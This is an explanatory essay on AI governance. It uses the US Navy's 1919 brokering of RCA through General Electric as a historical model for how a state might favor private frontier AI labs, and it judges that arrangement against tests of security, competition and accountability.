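# Is a state-brokered private champion a workable model for governing frontier AI?

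## What is a state-brokered private champion?

A state-brokered private champion is a privately owned company that government officials help to create, or favor over its rivals, so that it serves a national purpose without the state running it. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) is an early American example. In 1919 US naval officers wanted to keep the country's overseas radio traffic out of British control. Congress had just refused to let the Navy own the stations, so the officers turned to General Electric, the electrical manufacturer, which set up RCA. A few private American companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some proposals would have the US government make a similar arrangement with one or more of them.

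A state-brokered private champion is a privately owned firm that the state helps form or favors, with limits on foreign ownership and informal government oversight. RCA had all of these features. Its shares went to General Electric and to the shareholders of American Marconi, the British-controlled company whose business RCA took over. The Navy urged General Electric to act and lent it an officer to help draft a federal charter, an act of Congress that would have set the new company's privileges and duties. Congress never granted one, and RCA became an ordinary Delaware corporation on 17 October 1919.

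RCA's own articles of incorporation allowed only US citizens to serve as directors or officers and let foreigners hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, according to *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), a retired naval captain's account. Another article let the government take part in the company's affairs "as the directors might vote advisable." The board then invited President Woodrow Wilson to name a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. This is informal oversight, in which the government exerts influence through requests, contracts, favors and threats, without a statute that defines anyone's powers or duties.

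Other countries had similar companies. In *Radio Versus Cable*, Headrick describes how the German government encouraged two electrical manufacturers, Siemens and AEG, to found Telefunken. The company supplied German ships with radio and by 1906 was building a giant station near Berlin.

### How the model differs from its neighbors

A state-brokered private champion differs from chartered companies and ordinary competitive firms in who makes the decisions and who has to answer for them. Ownership alone does not identify a champion, since private shareholders own most of those companies too.

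| Arrangement | Who owns | Who decides | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition under law | Private shareholders of many firms | Each firm, within rules that bind all of them | Each firm, to regulators, courts and customers |
| Chartered company | Usually private shareholders | The board, within the powers its charter sets | The board, for duties that the legislature wrote and can amend |
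| State-brokered private champion | Private shareholders, mostly nationals | The board, after private talks with officials | The board, to its shareholders; for the national purpose, nobody by statute |
| Consortium (several firms sharing research, facilities or rights) | The member firms, sometimes with the state | A joint body for the shared work, each firm for the rest | The members, under their agreement |
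| State shareholding | Private shareholders and the state | The board, with the state voting or pressing as an investor | The board, to all shareholders; officials, for the public's stake |
| Nationalization | The state, or private owners under direct state control | Officials or the managers they appoint | The government, to the legislature and voters |

Real cases fall between the rows. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum that starts with much milder controls, such as licenses for computing power and priority access for the state. The essay expects the United States to stop short of seizure and treat AI companies much like defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and a government claim to priority in a crisis. Mandatory reporting alone would move such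 a company some way from the RCA model, because it would be a legal duty that officials could enforce.

The brokered company also fits a pattern in American communications policy. *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977) describes a tendency to give new communications systems unconditional public seed money, or to end government ownership as soon as possible, and then to rely on the market for much of the public's protection. Congress paid for Samuel Morse's first telegraph line, and private firms ran the telegraph after that. The government became much more involved in radio before it withdrew.

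### Radio, cables and the Navy before 1919

In 1919, operators used long-distance radio as a wireless telegraph, sending coded messages to ships and across oceans for governments, businesses and newspapers. Entertainment came later. White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)* dates the start of Westinghouse's public broadcasting service near Pittsburgh to November 1920.

Britain led in the rival technology, the submarine cable. In 1908 British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's cable network, by Headrick's figures, against 19.5 percent for American firms and 9.4 percent for French ones. Britain's commercial position was slightly weaker than these shares suggest, since two American companies owned the busiest Atlantic cables. But many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies, which gave Britain more political power than its share of ownership suggests. British officials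 could read, censor or stop other countries' telegrams, and first did so during the Anglo-Boer War of 1899–1902. The United States was exposed too. In the lecture *The United States Naval Communication Service*, Bryant (1919), the Navy's acting communications chief, counted only one cable that ran from the United States to continental Europe without touching other foreign soil, and a French company owned it.

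Radio offered a way around this. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2016) argues that German beliefs about British misuse of cables drove Germany's investment in wireless.

Part of the fear soon came true. Britain cut the submarine cables to Germany in August 1914, as 1914-1918-online's *Technical Development* recounts, and a German state-owned agency sent its news by wireless instead. The remaining Atlantic cables became so crowded that the US government struggled to conduct military and diplomatic business overseas. War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth* gives this as a reason for the heavy American investment in radio that followed.

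Few could afford to enter the business. Long-distance transmitters then used waves measured in kilometers, which required enormous antennas and a lot of electricity. Headrick notes that a pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, when a Model T car cost $300. General Electric's Alexanderson alternator was among the best transmitters. It produced a high-power continuous wave, while older equipment relied on sparks. Patents were another barrier. No single company held enough of them to build a complete radio system, so firms needed cross-licenses, which are agreements to let each other use their patents. A patent pool is a set of these agreements that puts several companies' patents under common terms.

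By 1912 the only important radio operating company left in the United States was American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi. During the First World War, a federal agency asked it for an affidavit that US citizens owned more than half its stock. Howeth (1963) reports in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* that the company could not supply one.

The Navy took control of radio stations when the United States entered the war. Wilson's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), issued on 6 April, put every station the Navy needed under government control and allowed the rest to be closed. The order relied on a defined emergency power in a 1912 radio act. By Bryant's count, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations and built 67 more on land. Wartime control met little opposition in Congress. Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 178* (1918) records a House vote of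 222 to 4 to let the president take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems for the duration of the war, with compensation for their owners.

Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to keep the stations afterwards. A week before the takeover, he told Congress that private stations were a serious menace to American neutrality and that the power to seize them once war broke out was not enough (Daniels, 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*). He argued that government stations could also serve commerce in peacetime, and he complained of interference between stations, duplicated effort and poor discipline on the air. These were real problems, though licensing rules might have dealt with several of them without a change of owner.

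While a bill for state ownership was pending in Congress, the Navy bought most of what the bill covered. It acquired the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and American Marconi's coastal stations, apart from four high-power ones. The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) reported that the Navy already owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations. Hearings on the bill opened on 12 December 1918, and Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania rebuked Daniels for spending public money on the purchases after the committee had declined to approve them.

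Private companies and radio engineers opposed the bill. American Marconi had set out much of their case in 1916, against an earlier draft that gave the government more power over radio. The company argued that the government would compete with private stations while regulating their rates, and could undercut them until they closed. It also warned that a single official could keep a new device out of use by refusing a license. American Marconi had an obvious interest in making this case, but the conflict between regulator and competitor was real. *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, a press report from the last day of the hearings, mentions one witness, a student of electrophysics, who thought government ownership would instead stimulate invention and treat inventors more fairly.

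The committee put off its decision until after the Christmas recess and voted unanimously on 16 January 1919 to set the bill aside. Howeth attributes this partly to the November elections, in which the Republicans, who favored private industry, had won both houses. Most Navy officials then shifted their support to a strong American-controlled company. Daniels held out for state ownership, but he conceded in his final annual report, for 1920, that if the government did not have exclusive control of radio, a private monopoly should.

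### Frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyze documents or carry out research tasks. Each model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Three American companies lead, and none holds the position in AI that American Marconi held in radio. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic first in mid-November, OpenAI second and Google close behind (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order depends on the test, and nine days later *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed OpenAI's model first. Models whose weights anyone may download trail further back. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1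 Pro, 12 points behind the leader on its index. The gap had previously been 3 points, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights, and the models already available to download scored no higher.

States want influence over these companies because the same model can serve a hospital, a bank, a spy agency or a criminal. The Cairo Review lists cyber operations, biological risk, intelligence, military planning and economic management among the uses that concern governments. The companies want government help with chips, electricity, building permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. The two sides can therefore bargain with each other, often without a new law.

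### Three tests

Security, competition and accountability are the standards for judging the radio settlement and its possible successors. An arrangement gets credit only for results it helped produce. If an American company prospers because it had better machines or richer investors, its success does not show that its ownership rules achieved anything.

To meet the security test, an arrangement must keep foreign powers from directing the company or cutting off its service, protect its technology from theft, and prevent dangerous use. A limit on foreign ownership helps mainly with the first. It cannot stop eavesdropping, which was always easier on radio than on cable, or the theft of a model's weights. It also does not prevent dangerous use, since a wholly American company can sell a harmful service to a lawful customer, including its own government.

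Under the competition test, new firms should be able to enter the market without the champion's permission, customers should be able to switch suppliers if prices rise or service worsens, and rivals should be able to obtain essential inputs. These were mainly patents in radio, and they include advanced chips and large amounts of computing power in AI. A government may decide that security justifies a monopoly, but the loss of competition is still a disadvantage, and the government has to show what the public gets in return.

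Accountability requires duties that the public can read, an authority with the legal power to enforce them, and enough published information for outsiders to check whether the company complies. Putting an official in board meetings may meet none of these conditions, even if the official learns a great deal. The fight over Daniels's bill came closer, because Edmonds could challenge a cabinet secretary about the station purchases at a public hearing, and five weeks later the committee used its power to refuse the law Daniels wanted.

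## How did the US Navy broker a private radio company in 1919?

In April 1919, two US Navy officers persuaded General Electric to give up a $3 million sale, though they had no authority to order it to. In return they offered the company a protected American radio business, but they could not deliver the protection. The Secretary of the Navy declined to sign the contract they had drafted. General Electric went ahead without the contract, bought out the British holding in American Marconi and set up RCA.

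### The Marconi order

The British and American Marconi companies had wanted the Alexanderson alternator since 1915. The British company had only one high-power transmitter design of its own, a refined version of the old spark transmitter. General Electric needed a buyer. Aitken (1985), whose history *The Continuous Wave* draws on General Electric's internal letters, notes that the company had not yet earned any money from its larger alternators.

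Talks resumed at the end of February 1919. A month later the Marconi negotiators were ready to order at least 24 alternators, 14 for the American company and 10 for the British. Howeth puts the offer at $3,048,000, or $127,000 for each transmitter. General Electric also asked for a royalty of 7.5 percent of the gross revenue of each transmitting unit and later lowered this to 5 percent. The Marconi negotiators refused to pay any royalty and offered $1 million in cash instead, which General Electric turned down.

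General Electric also refused to grant exclusive rights, but the order would have had much the same effect for a time, because no other customer could have expected an alternator before the summer of 1921. The factory expected to ship one within eight months, a second by the end of a year and two a month after that.

RCA later maintained that only the government's intervention had stopped this sale, but the letters suggest that the sale was already in doubt. On 31 March Edmund Edwards, who ran General Electric's radio sales, recommended approaching an American telegraph company because he saw no way to reach terms with Marconi. Four days later Ernst Alexanderson, the alternator's designer, wrote that he would rather see Marconi adopt some other system than give up the royalty. Aitken concedes that General Electric would have worked out some contract if it had no alternative. But the Navy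 was asking the company to drop a deal that several of its own people no longer wanted.

### How the Navy got involved

A letter from General Electric gave the Navy a chance to intervene. In February an admiral had asked to borrow Alexanderson to advise on a naval station, and General Electric's executives suspected the Navy of trying to get the company's technology without paying. Owen Young, the company's vice-president and general counsel, replied on 29 March to Franklin Roosevelt, the future president, who was acting Navy secretary while Josephus Daniels was in Europe. Young mentioned the Marconi talks, and Aitken reads the letter as notice that General Electric would sell unless the Navy acted. Roosevelt asked the company to wait for a conference on 11 April.

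Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, who headed the radio division of the Navy's engineering bureau, acted sooner. His friend Edwards kept him informed about the negotiations. In January, Hooper and a fellow officer, E. H. Loftin, had looked for an American company that could take over long-distance radio. Hooper could think of only General Electric and the telephone company AT&T, and AT&T had returned to wire communication. In February he persuaded Daniels to recall Rear Admiral William Bullard from the Adriatic as director of naval communications, because dealing with General Electric and Marconi called for an officer senior to him.

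Hooper briefed Bullard on 3 April and later set out his reasoning in Radio Broadcast (1922). He argued that British Marconi did not need exclusive rights to win, because the factory's first output would give it a lead that no other company could close, and American investors would then refuse to fund a rival. The Swedish minister in Washington had a similar fear. His government wanted a single alternator for a link to the United States that Britain did not control, and he hurried to Bullard when he heard the size of the Marconi order.

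Hooper telephoned Edwards, asked him to delay the contract and arranged a meeting in New York. He spent two hours on the train coaching Bullard. Accounts of the meeting's date differ. Howeth describes one meeting on 7 April and a second on 8 April, while Hooper's article mentions only the 7th. General Electric's correspondence points to a single conference on 8 April, and Aitken accepts that date.

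### The conference of 8 April

Bullard spoke first, saying that in the Far East he had seen American business messages held up on foreign-controlled cables. He asked the General Electric executives, as patriotic Americans, not to sell alternators to either Marconi company, because the sale would give Britain a substantial monopoly of world communications. He wanted a Monroe Doctrine for radio, modeled on the nineteenth-century American policy of keeping European powers from extending their control in the Americas.

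Young answered that General Electric made equipment to sell and that the Marconi companies were practically the only large customers for the alternator. He asked how the company was to recover what it had spent. That amount is uncertain. Howeth gives more than $1 million, but Edwards, in an internal estimate of 21 June 1919 that Aitken cites, put spending on the alternator to that date at $550,000, none of it recovered. Edwards's figure deserves more weight because he was close to the business and wrote at the time, though it may leave out related radio work. Alexanderson's whole department had been spending about $200,000 a year on radio.

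Bullard had no answer for Young that morning. Hooper had kept a new operating company out of the presentation because he wanted General Electric to suggest it. After lunch Charles Coffin, General Electric's chairman, joined the group, and Hooper made the proposal himself. General Electric would help create an American-controlled company to buy and run the alternators. The Navy would do all it properly could to get that company a monopoly of long-range radio. It would offer the patents it had bought from the Federal Telegraph Company and those the government had seized from the Germans, and it would help win concessions abroad.

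Howeth places this suggestion a few days later, in Washington. In May, Albert Davis, the head of General Electric's patent department, wrote a report that supports the earlier date, although he credited the offer to Bullard. Hooper also wrote in Radio Broadcast that the Navy suggested an operating company at the New York conference. General Electric formally ended the Marconi talks on 9 April.

During the lunch break, Bullard had taken Young aside and told him, "as a state secret," that President Woodrow Wilson had personally asked Bullard to dissuade General Electric from selling the alternators to Marconi. Wilson believed that oil, transport and communications would decide which country led the world, and Britain already dominated two of the three. Young passed this on to Coffin, who then came into the meeting.

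Wilson probably did not make so specific a request. Hooper recalled that only days earlier Bullard had said he had "no inkling" of what the president wanted. According to Hooper, Wilson's doctor, Cary Grayson, had passed on a vague instruction in Paris to look into something important about radio. Bullard later wrote that he first heard officially of the Marconi negotiations after he reached his desk in Washington. Young first told the story in public in 1929, when, as Howeth points out, both Wilson and Bullard were dead. Grayson supported part of it that year, but the historian who held Grayson's diary told Aitken that it contained no mention of the episode.

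Howeth still thinks Bullard's conduct shows he carried instructions, possibly secret ones. Hooper's version is also open to doubt, because he dictated it years later and wanted credit for founding RCA. The accounts fit together best if Wilson gave a general order to protect American radio and Bullard, after Hooper's coaching, turned it into a request about one machine. Young, an experienced negotiator, apparently never checked, and Aitken suspects he saw no advantage for the company in doing so.

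### A contract that nobody signed

Loftin had a draft agreement ready by 10 April, and Davis and the Navy's lawyers revised it over the following weeks. They planned to submit it to Congress because the new company was to have a federal charter. Legislators could then have examined the agreement and changed it.

Howeth dates the finished draft to 30 May. Aitken identifies the last version as one of 3 May, which fits the other evidence better, since by about 12 May Daniels had ordered the officers to stop. Under the 3 May draft, the government would keep short-range communication with ships and its own long-distance messages. The company would get commercial long-distance traffic and build a chain of stations for international service. The government would assign the company permanent radio channels and protect them from interference as far as possible. The two sides would also exchange patent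 rights.

Earlier drafts went much further. The 11 April draft committed the Navy to urge Congress to give the company the "sole right" to high-power communication in the United States. The officers were willing to defend that language in public, but General Electric's lawyers removed it. Young had consulted William McAdoo, a former treasury secretary practicing law in New York, and McAdoo's partner advised the company on the changes. Aitken thinks the lawyers were wise, because requesting a legal monopoly would have provoked antitrust feeling in Congress and added nothing to the company's income. Howeth describes a draft that still contained the Navy's promise to seek a monopoly, so he was probably working from an earlier text.

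General Electric would still have received substantial protection. It would have owned the Navy's patents on the arc transmitter, the main American alternative to its alternator, and could have denied them to any domestic competitor. Another clause would have barred the Navy secretary from letting the Federal Telegraph Company into long-distance work.

Roosevelt also struck out a passage stating that General Electric had formed the company at the government's suggestion. Bullard, Hooper and the General Electric executives asked him to restore it. He refused because the cabinet, and Daniels in particular, had never approved such a suggestion.

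The officers had cleared their plan with almost nobody. A few days after the New York conference, Young asked Bullard and Hooper what they meant by a partnership with the government, and said he needed some guarantee before he could raise capital. Hooper left the room, citing a pressing engagement. Roosevelt was prepared to sign as acting secretary, and he advised Bullard to cable the Navy's senior admiral in Paris "for information" instead of asking for authority. Davis, too, pressed to finish before Daniels came home.

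Hooper then cabled his chief, who was with Daniels in Europe, to describe the contract and ask for instructions. The chief took the message to Daniels, who told the officers to do nothing until he returned. At a meeting with General Electric on 23 May, Daniels objected to the appearance of monopoly and repeated his belief in government ownership. Aitken writes that Daniels doubted he could sign without the consent of Congress, while Howeth writes that Daniels said he had full authority but wanted to consult colleagues first. He never signed, and an attempt to get him the authority through a naval spending bill failed.

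Howeth, a naval officer, blames Daniels for failing to support his subordinates. Aitken replies that the subordinates had pursued a policy that Daniels never authorized and that contradicted his own. Aitken's view of the contract seems fairer. But Daniels also left General Electric without an answer for two months, after his department had persuaded it to give up its customer. Even Roosevelt, who had been ready to sign, told a Senate subcommittee in August that he still preferred government ownership.

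### Pressure without legal authority

General Electric's own leverage was the threat to go back to Marconi. On 16 June Young wrote to Bullard that Daniels should either proceed with the plan or release the company from the Navy's request. Two weeks later Davis urged Young to take much the same course.

Hooper answered with a threat about American Marconi's station at New Brunswick, New Jersey, which the Navy was running under its wartime powers. The station's alternator, still nominally General Electric's property, had carried most of the transatlantic radio traffic in the last months of the war. On 15 July Hooper told Young that the Navy would remove the alternator and store it at the Brooklyn Navy Yard before returning the station. He also said that a second machine on order should stay at the factory. Young objected that all commercial radio communication with Europe would stop. Hooper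 cheerfully agreed and added that no other station in the country could take over.

Hooper then raised the issue of patents. General Electric and AT&T both claimed rights in the vacuum tube, which was about to transform radio. If the government's patent board asked the Navy where its interests lay, he said, the Navy would have to name Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. AT&T had promised the government a license and offered to forgive any royalties already due. Young replied that taking that position would automatically cancel the proposed contract.

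None of this gave the Navy a legal right to choose General Electric's customers, but the company paid attention anyway. Young explained why to Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, at lunch on 12 May. General Electric dealt with so many government departments, Young said, that "even an office boy or a clerk" could stop one of its plans with a letter or a telephone call.

Aitken doubts that Young meant this remark literally. Young owed Nally an excuse for walking out of negotiations that Marconi had conducted in good faith, and government orders were a convenient one. At the same lunch he said that he was "almost inclined" to deny the government's right to force General Electric into competition with American Marconi, so he could evidently imagine refusing. The first remark still describes a real weakness, because any department that bought General Electric's products or had a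 say in its patent disputes could hurt the company without giving a reason.

American Marconi had more to fear from the New Brunswick threat, since it would have recovered a station that could not reach Europe. Aitken reads the threat as a way to push the company into General Electric's new venture, and wonders whether its directors would have been so willing without it. The threat probably had a smaller effect, because Nally and Young had agreed on the outline of a deal by 19 May and had a draft by 12 July, three days before Hooper spoke to Young. American Marconi had also already sold its coastal stations and knew the Navy would obstruct it.

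Nally, Young, Bullard and Hooper met Secretary Daniels on 21 July. Daniels agreed to leave the alternator in place. Young described General Electric's plans for the new company and made clear that he was informing Daniels, not asking for his approval. Daniels grumbled that the promoters might overcapitalize the company or "rob the public in some other way," but he did not forbid the plan.

By his own account, Hooper found Young discouraged in the corridor afterwards and told him, "you don't need that charter." He said that General Electric had the patents and the alternators and could take over the existing stations. He added that any competitor would need at least two years to catch up, and that nobody would invest in one for many years. Young agreed at once. Hooper took credit for the decision in his memoirs, but General Electric had already planned, in a paper of 19 June, to go ahead if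 the government agreement fell through. Hooper's main contribution was to assure Young that the Navy's radio officers would not object.

The lack of a charter later hurt RCA. Aitken argues that a charter would have helped the company more than the privileges written into it, because RCA could have cited it as a record of its public purpose when critics attacked it as a monopoly. The public also lost out, because Congress never had the chance to attach duties to the privileges.

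By the July meeting, the Navy had also dropped its original demand. Davis and Young told Bullard that they would probably sell some alternators to British Marconi after all. He asked only that they not sell them "all over the world" and that they get an agreement to exchange traffic in return.

### The price of removing British control

General Electric knew how to build transmitters but had never run a radio service. American Marconi had the stations, managers and telegraph operators that the new company needed. American Marconi's British parent owned 364,826 of its two million shares, about 18 percent. Other foreigners held roughly 950,000 more, and US residents held only about a third.

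Davis and Nally sailed to London to buy British Marconi's shares in American Marconi from Godfrey Isaacs, the British company's managing director. The shares had traded in New York at about $4.50 in May, and Davis offered their face value of $5. Isaacs asked for £2 a share, or $8.40 at the exchange rate he proposed. He also asked why British Marconi could not hold stock in the new company instead. Young cabled from New York that Washington would not accept any remaining British stake. General Electric could have hired operators and built stations elsewhere, but only Isaacs could sell it an American Marconi free of its British parent. Isaacs was under some pressure too, because, according to Howeth, the British directors feared Congress might legislate against foreign control of stations on American soil.

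The two sides signed a preliminary agreement on 5 September, alongside a plan to divide the world's radio markets between them. The shares cost $2,947,738. General Electric would pay $2,212,738 in cash, after subtracting the £175,000 ($735,000) that British Marconi owed it for the exclusive use of its radio patents in the British Empire.

| | After the patent offset | Before the patent offset |
|---|---|---|
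| Price of the shares | $2,212,738 | $2,947,738 |
| Price per share | $6.07 | $8.08 |
| Market value at $4.50 a share | $1,641,717 | $1,641,717 |
| Premium over market value | $571,021 | $1,306,021 |
| Premium as a percentage | 35% | 80% |

The larger premium is the better measure if the patent rights were worth $735,000, because General Electric gave up those rights as well as the cash. If nobody else would have paid for them, the smaller figure is closer to what the company sacrificed. The bargaining does not establish what the rights were worth, since Davis first asked for about £7 million for them, 40 times what he accepted.

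The market price is also an uncertain baseline. Isaacs said in August that the shares were selling in London for 32 to 33 shillings, or $6.72 to $6.93 at his exchange rate. General Electric's comptroller had valued American Marconi at $6 a share in July, almost exactly the cash price. The Navy's hostility may also have held the New York price down. Aitken concludes that British Marconi's stockholders "collected the rent that American nationalism created." The premium over the New York price supports this, but the rent would be much smaller, or zero, if measured from the London price.

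General Electric paid to remove the British holding in American Marconi, at no direct cost to the Treasury. The other stockholders received no cash and would exchange their shares for stock in RCA, but first they had to approve the sale of American Marconi's assets. In a circular printed in Wireless Age's *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (1919), the company's president, John Griggs, warned them that officials had a "very strong and irremovable objection" to the British interest, and that many in Congress shared it.

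The vote gave Isaacs another chance to bargain. British Marconi's shares and every share held in the United States totaled less than 51 percent, so General Electric needed the votes of other European stockholders, who looked to Isaacs for advice. He insisted that Nally become RCA's first president. Officials in Washington then worried that the old Marconi organization was taking over General Electric's radio business. Young had not planned to become chairman of the board, but he took the post to reassure them.

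Young also asked Bullard for a statement that the merger was desirable. The secretary of the navy had never endorsed it, but Bullard, a naval officer, replied that he was "entirely in accord" with the British company voting its stock for the transfer. Young forwarded the letter to Isaacs. The stockholders approved the sale on 20 November by 1,192,092 shares to 6.

### RCA's articles of incorporation

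By then RCA had been a Delaware corporation for a month. Its articles required directors and officers to be US citizens, barred foreigners from holding or voting more than 20 percent of the stock, and left government participation to a vote of the directors. Howeth notes that foreigners' shares had "Foreign Share Certificate" printed on the front.

The June planning paper shows how the promoters meant the limit on foreign stock to work. Stockholders of any nationality could vote one fifth of the shares between them, but only US citizens could vote the rest. The promoters wanted to restrict foreign votes more than foreign investment, which suited a company whose new stockholders included thousands of Europeans. British Marconi accepted a stricter rule, promising not to acquire any RCA shares before 1945 without RCA's written consent.

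The Navy would have had more power under the unsigned contract.

| Subject | Unsigned Navy contract | RCA as formed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign votes | US citizens always to control 80 percent of the voting power | No more than 20 percent of the stock for foreigners to hold and vote |
| Citizenship | Required of station operators | Required of directors and officers |
| Government at the board | A representative with the right to attend every meeting, without a vote | Participation as the directors might vote advisable |
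| Sales of long-distance equipment | Only with the Navy's written consent | At the company's discretion |
| Agreements with foreign companies or governments | Only with the Navy's written consent | At the company's discretion |
| Radio channels | Permanent assignment by the government | No guarantee |

RCA kept the limit on foreign votes almost unchanged. That rule barely constrained General Electric, since its own shareholding and the purchase from Isaacs had already put the company in American hands. The Navy lost its veto over equipment sales and foreign agreements, which would have constrained the business every year. It also lost the right to send a representative to board meetings, though the directors soon chose to invite one, and Wilson approved Bullard for the role in January 1920.

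## Did the settlement secure American radio without state operation?

RCA put the country's commercial long-distance stations under American control within eleven months of the Navy's first meeting with General Electric. The settlement did much less to keep American technology from the British. British Marconi got two of the disputed alternators, and within about five years newer equipment had made the machines obsolete. The Navy kept its own radio network, so the state gave up only the commercial traffic.

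### American stations and direct circuits

The government returned the high-power stations to private operation on 1 March 1920. RCA took over transmitting stations in New Jersey, Massachusetts, California and Hawaii. Aitken judges that only two had reasonably adequate equipment: New Brunswick, which had an Alexanderson alternator, and Tuckerton, New Jersey. Tuckerton had belonged to a French company, the Compagnie Générale de Télégraphie sans Fil, which agreed in September 1919 to transfer it for two million francs and an annual rent. The settlement therefore removed a French owner as well as a British one.

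Commercial service to Britain began the same day. RCA opened circuits to Norway in May, Germany in August and France in December, and by 1923 it also reached Italy, Poland and Japan. Most of these countries had never had a direct telegraph link with the United States. American messages to continental Europe could now bypass British cables. In 1923 RCA carried about 30 percent of transatlantic traffic, competing with some seventeen cables. It carried half the traffic across the Pacific, where it competed with only one cable.

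RCA's transoceanic service stayed fairly small. It earned $2,138,626 in 1921, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). A subsidiary that later took over the service averaged about $4.25 million a year from 1929 to 1932. That figure includes domestic messages between fixed stations, so transoceanic revenue less than doubled in about a decade. RCA's sales of radio equipment, by contrast, had reached about $50 million by 1924.

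Not all of this service resulted from the settlement. The New Brunswick circuit continued one that the Navy had run since the last months of the war. Howeth notes that RCA reached Norway and Japan under agreements that American Marconi had already made. British Marconi wanted a transatlantic service too, and a company with a British parent would presumably have provided one.

RCA's own contribution was to give American directors the final say over routes and partners. This made less difference in peacetime than the Navy's alarm suggested, because American Marconi's managers had won considerable independence by 1918. It mattered more for a future war, when a British parent company might have had to follow its government's orders.

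### The South American trusteeship

RCA's plans for South America changed within two years. In November 1919 it had agreed with British Marconi to form a joint company. Each side would hold $2 million of stock, and RCA would name five of the nine directors and run the business. But French and German companies had also obtained radio concessions in Argentina, and there was too little traffic to support several rival stations.

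In October 1921 Young reached an agreement with the British, French and German companies to pool their South American rights. A board of trustees would hold the rights for the four companies in equal shares. Each company named two trustees, and RCA also chose the chairman, who had to be a prominent American with no connection to RCA. He could break ties and veto any majority decision he considered unfair to the minority.

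Howeth's conclusion that the veto gave RCA control of the group goes too far. The chairman could block a decision, but he could not make the other companies build a station, and he did not work for RCA. RCA had also given up a majority of directors and accepted two of the eight trustees. In return, it gained protection from being outvoted by the three European companies.

Young thought the Europeans were already too well established for the United States to keep them out. He was probably right, given their concessions in Argentina and British Marconi's position in Brazil. The Navy was less satisfied, and in December 1923 its acting secretary told the State Department that the trusteeship was not a bona fide American interest. The South American countries had no trustees.

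### What RCA conceded to British Marconi

The November 1919 agreement also divided most of the world between RCA and British Marconi. It determined where each company could use General Electric's and Marconi's patents.

| Territory | Main terms |
|---|---|
| United States | Exclusive to RCA |
| British Empire | Exclusive to British Marconi, with special terms for Canada |
| South America | A joint company under RCA's management |
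| Central America and the Caribbean | RCA could use Marconi patents; British Marconi could not use General Electric's |
| China | Reserved to British Marconi for the time being |
| France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands | British Marconi and its affiliates kept their existing concessions |
| Most other countries | Neutral: both companies could compete |

RCA thus agreed to stay out of the empire whose cables had alarmed the Navy. It probably lost little business there, because the British government was planning its own chain of imperial radio stations and had rejected even British Marconi's proposal to build it. China was a more serious concession, and RCA and the Navy later quarreled over how to enter that market.

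RCA also agreed to supply British Marconi with alternators. It would charge 2.5 percent above its own cost for machines used in the empire and 10 percent for those used in neutral countries. Two years after Bullard asked General Electric to refuse such sales, British Marconi installed a pair at Carnarvon in Wales. RCA had reason to want them there, since Carnarvon was the other end of the circuit from New Brunswick.

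By Aitken's count, General Electric built twenty of the large alternators. RCA received twelve, slightly fewer than the fourteen that American Marconi had planned to order. British Marconi got two instead of ten, and Sweden, Poland and Brazil got two each.

The British total fell mostly because a government committee in London recommended vacuum-tube transmitters for the imperial chain in 1920 and dismissed alternators on technical and economic grounds. British Marconi then had little use for more than two alternators. American control over sales probably had little effect on the total.

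### How quickly the alternator aged

Hooper feared in 1919 that the first buyer of alternators would keep its lead. This was plausible because wavelengths were scarce, and a company that arrived late might find none available. Engineers believed that only very long waves could cross an ocean reliably. Alexanderson estimated that the band between 10,000 and 20,000 meters had room for just twelve first-class stations unless antennas and receivers improved greatly.

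But the alternator, which the Navy had tried to guard, was near the end of its development, and well-informed engineers already expected the vacuum tube to replace it. Tubes could generate continuous radio waves without heavy rotating machinery, and British engineers led in high-power tubes. After a visit in 1920, Hooper reported that Britain's 10-kilowatt tubes were "far ahead of anything in the United States." The following year, while in England, Alexanderson received cabled instructions to learn all he could about such tubes and ship samples home.

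The danger from Marconi was also smaller than it looked. Aitken calls the Marconi group of 1919 "largely a paper tiger" because it had neglected research before the war and had poor relations with the British government. The group still urgently needed modern transmitters, and a large early order would have helped it, but it could not have relied on alternators for long.

Shortwave radio then ended the shortage of wavelengths by making room for many more stations. In December 1921 American amateurs showed that short waves could carry signals across the Atlantic, although a British Marconi engineer had run successful long-distance tests at 100 meters the year before. Aitken estimates that an amateur with good equipment could do with one kilowatt what RCA and Marconi had been trying to do with 200.

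RCA had meanwhile begun Radio Central, a giant alternator station on Long Island. It had four of the planned five alternators in place by November 1921 but had suspended work by 1923. General Electric shipped its last two large alternators to Brazil in 1924, and they came back three years later to be scrapped.

Because of shortwave, British Marconi could not have used alternators to dominate long-distance radio much beyond the mid-1920s, even if the original Marconi sale had gone through. But by then it might have had well-established stations and contracts to exchange traffic with foreign telegraph services. Shortwave also made it cheaper for a foreign company to enter the American market, which made rules about station ownership more important.

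RCA's organization outlasted the alternator. The company had American Marconi's experienced operators and managers, its own traffic contracts abroad, and rights to General Electric's radio patents. It soon gained access to other large manufacturers' patents too. These assets let it change technologies. In 1923 it built an experimental shortwave transmitter in Maine, although British Marconi's tests from Cornwall a year later attracted more notice. Listeners in Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney received the Cornwall signals well.

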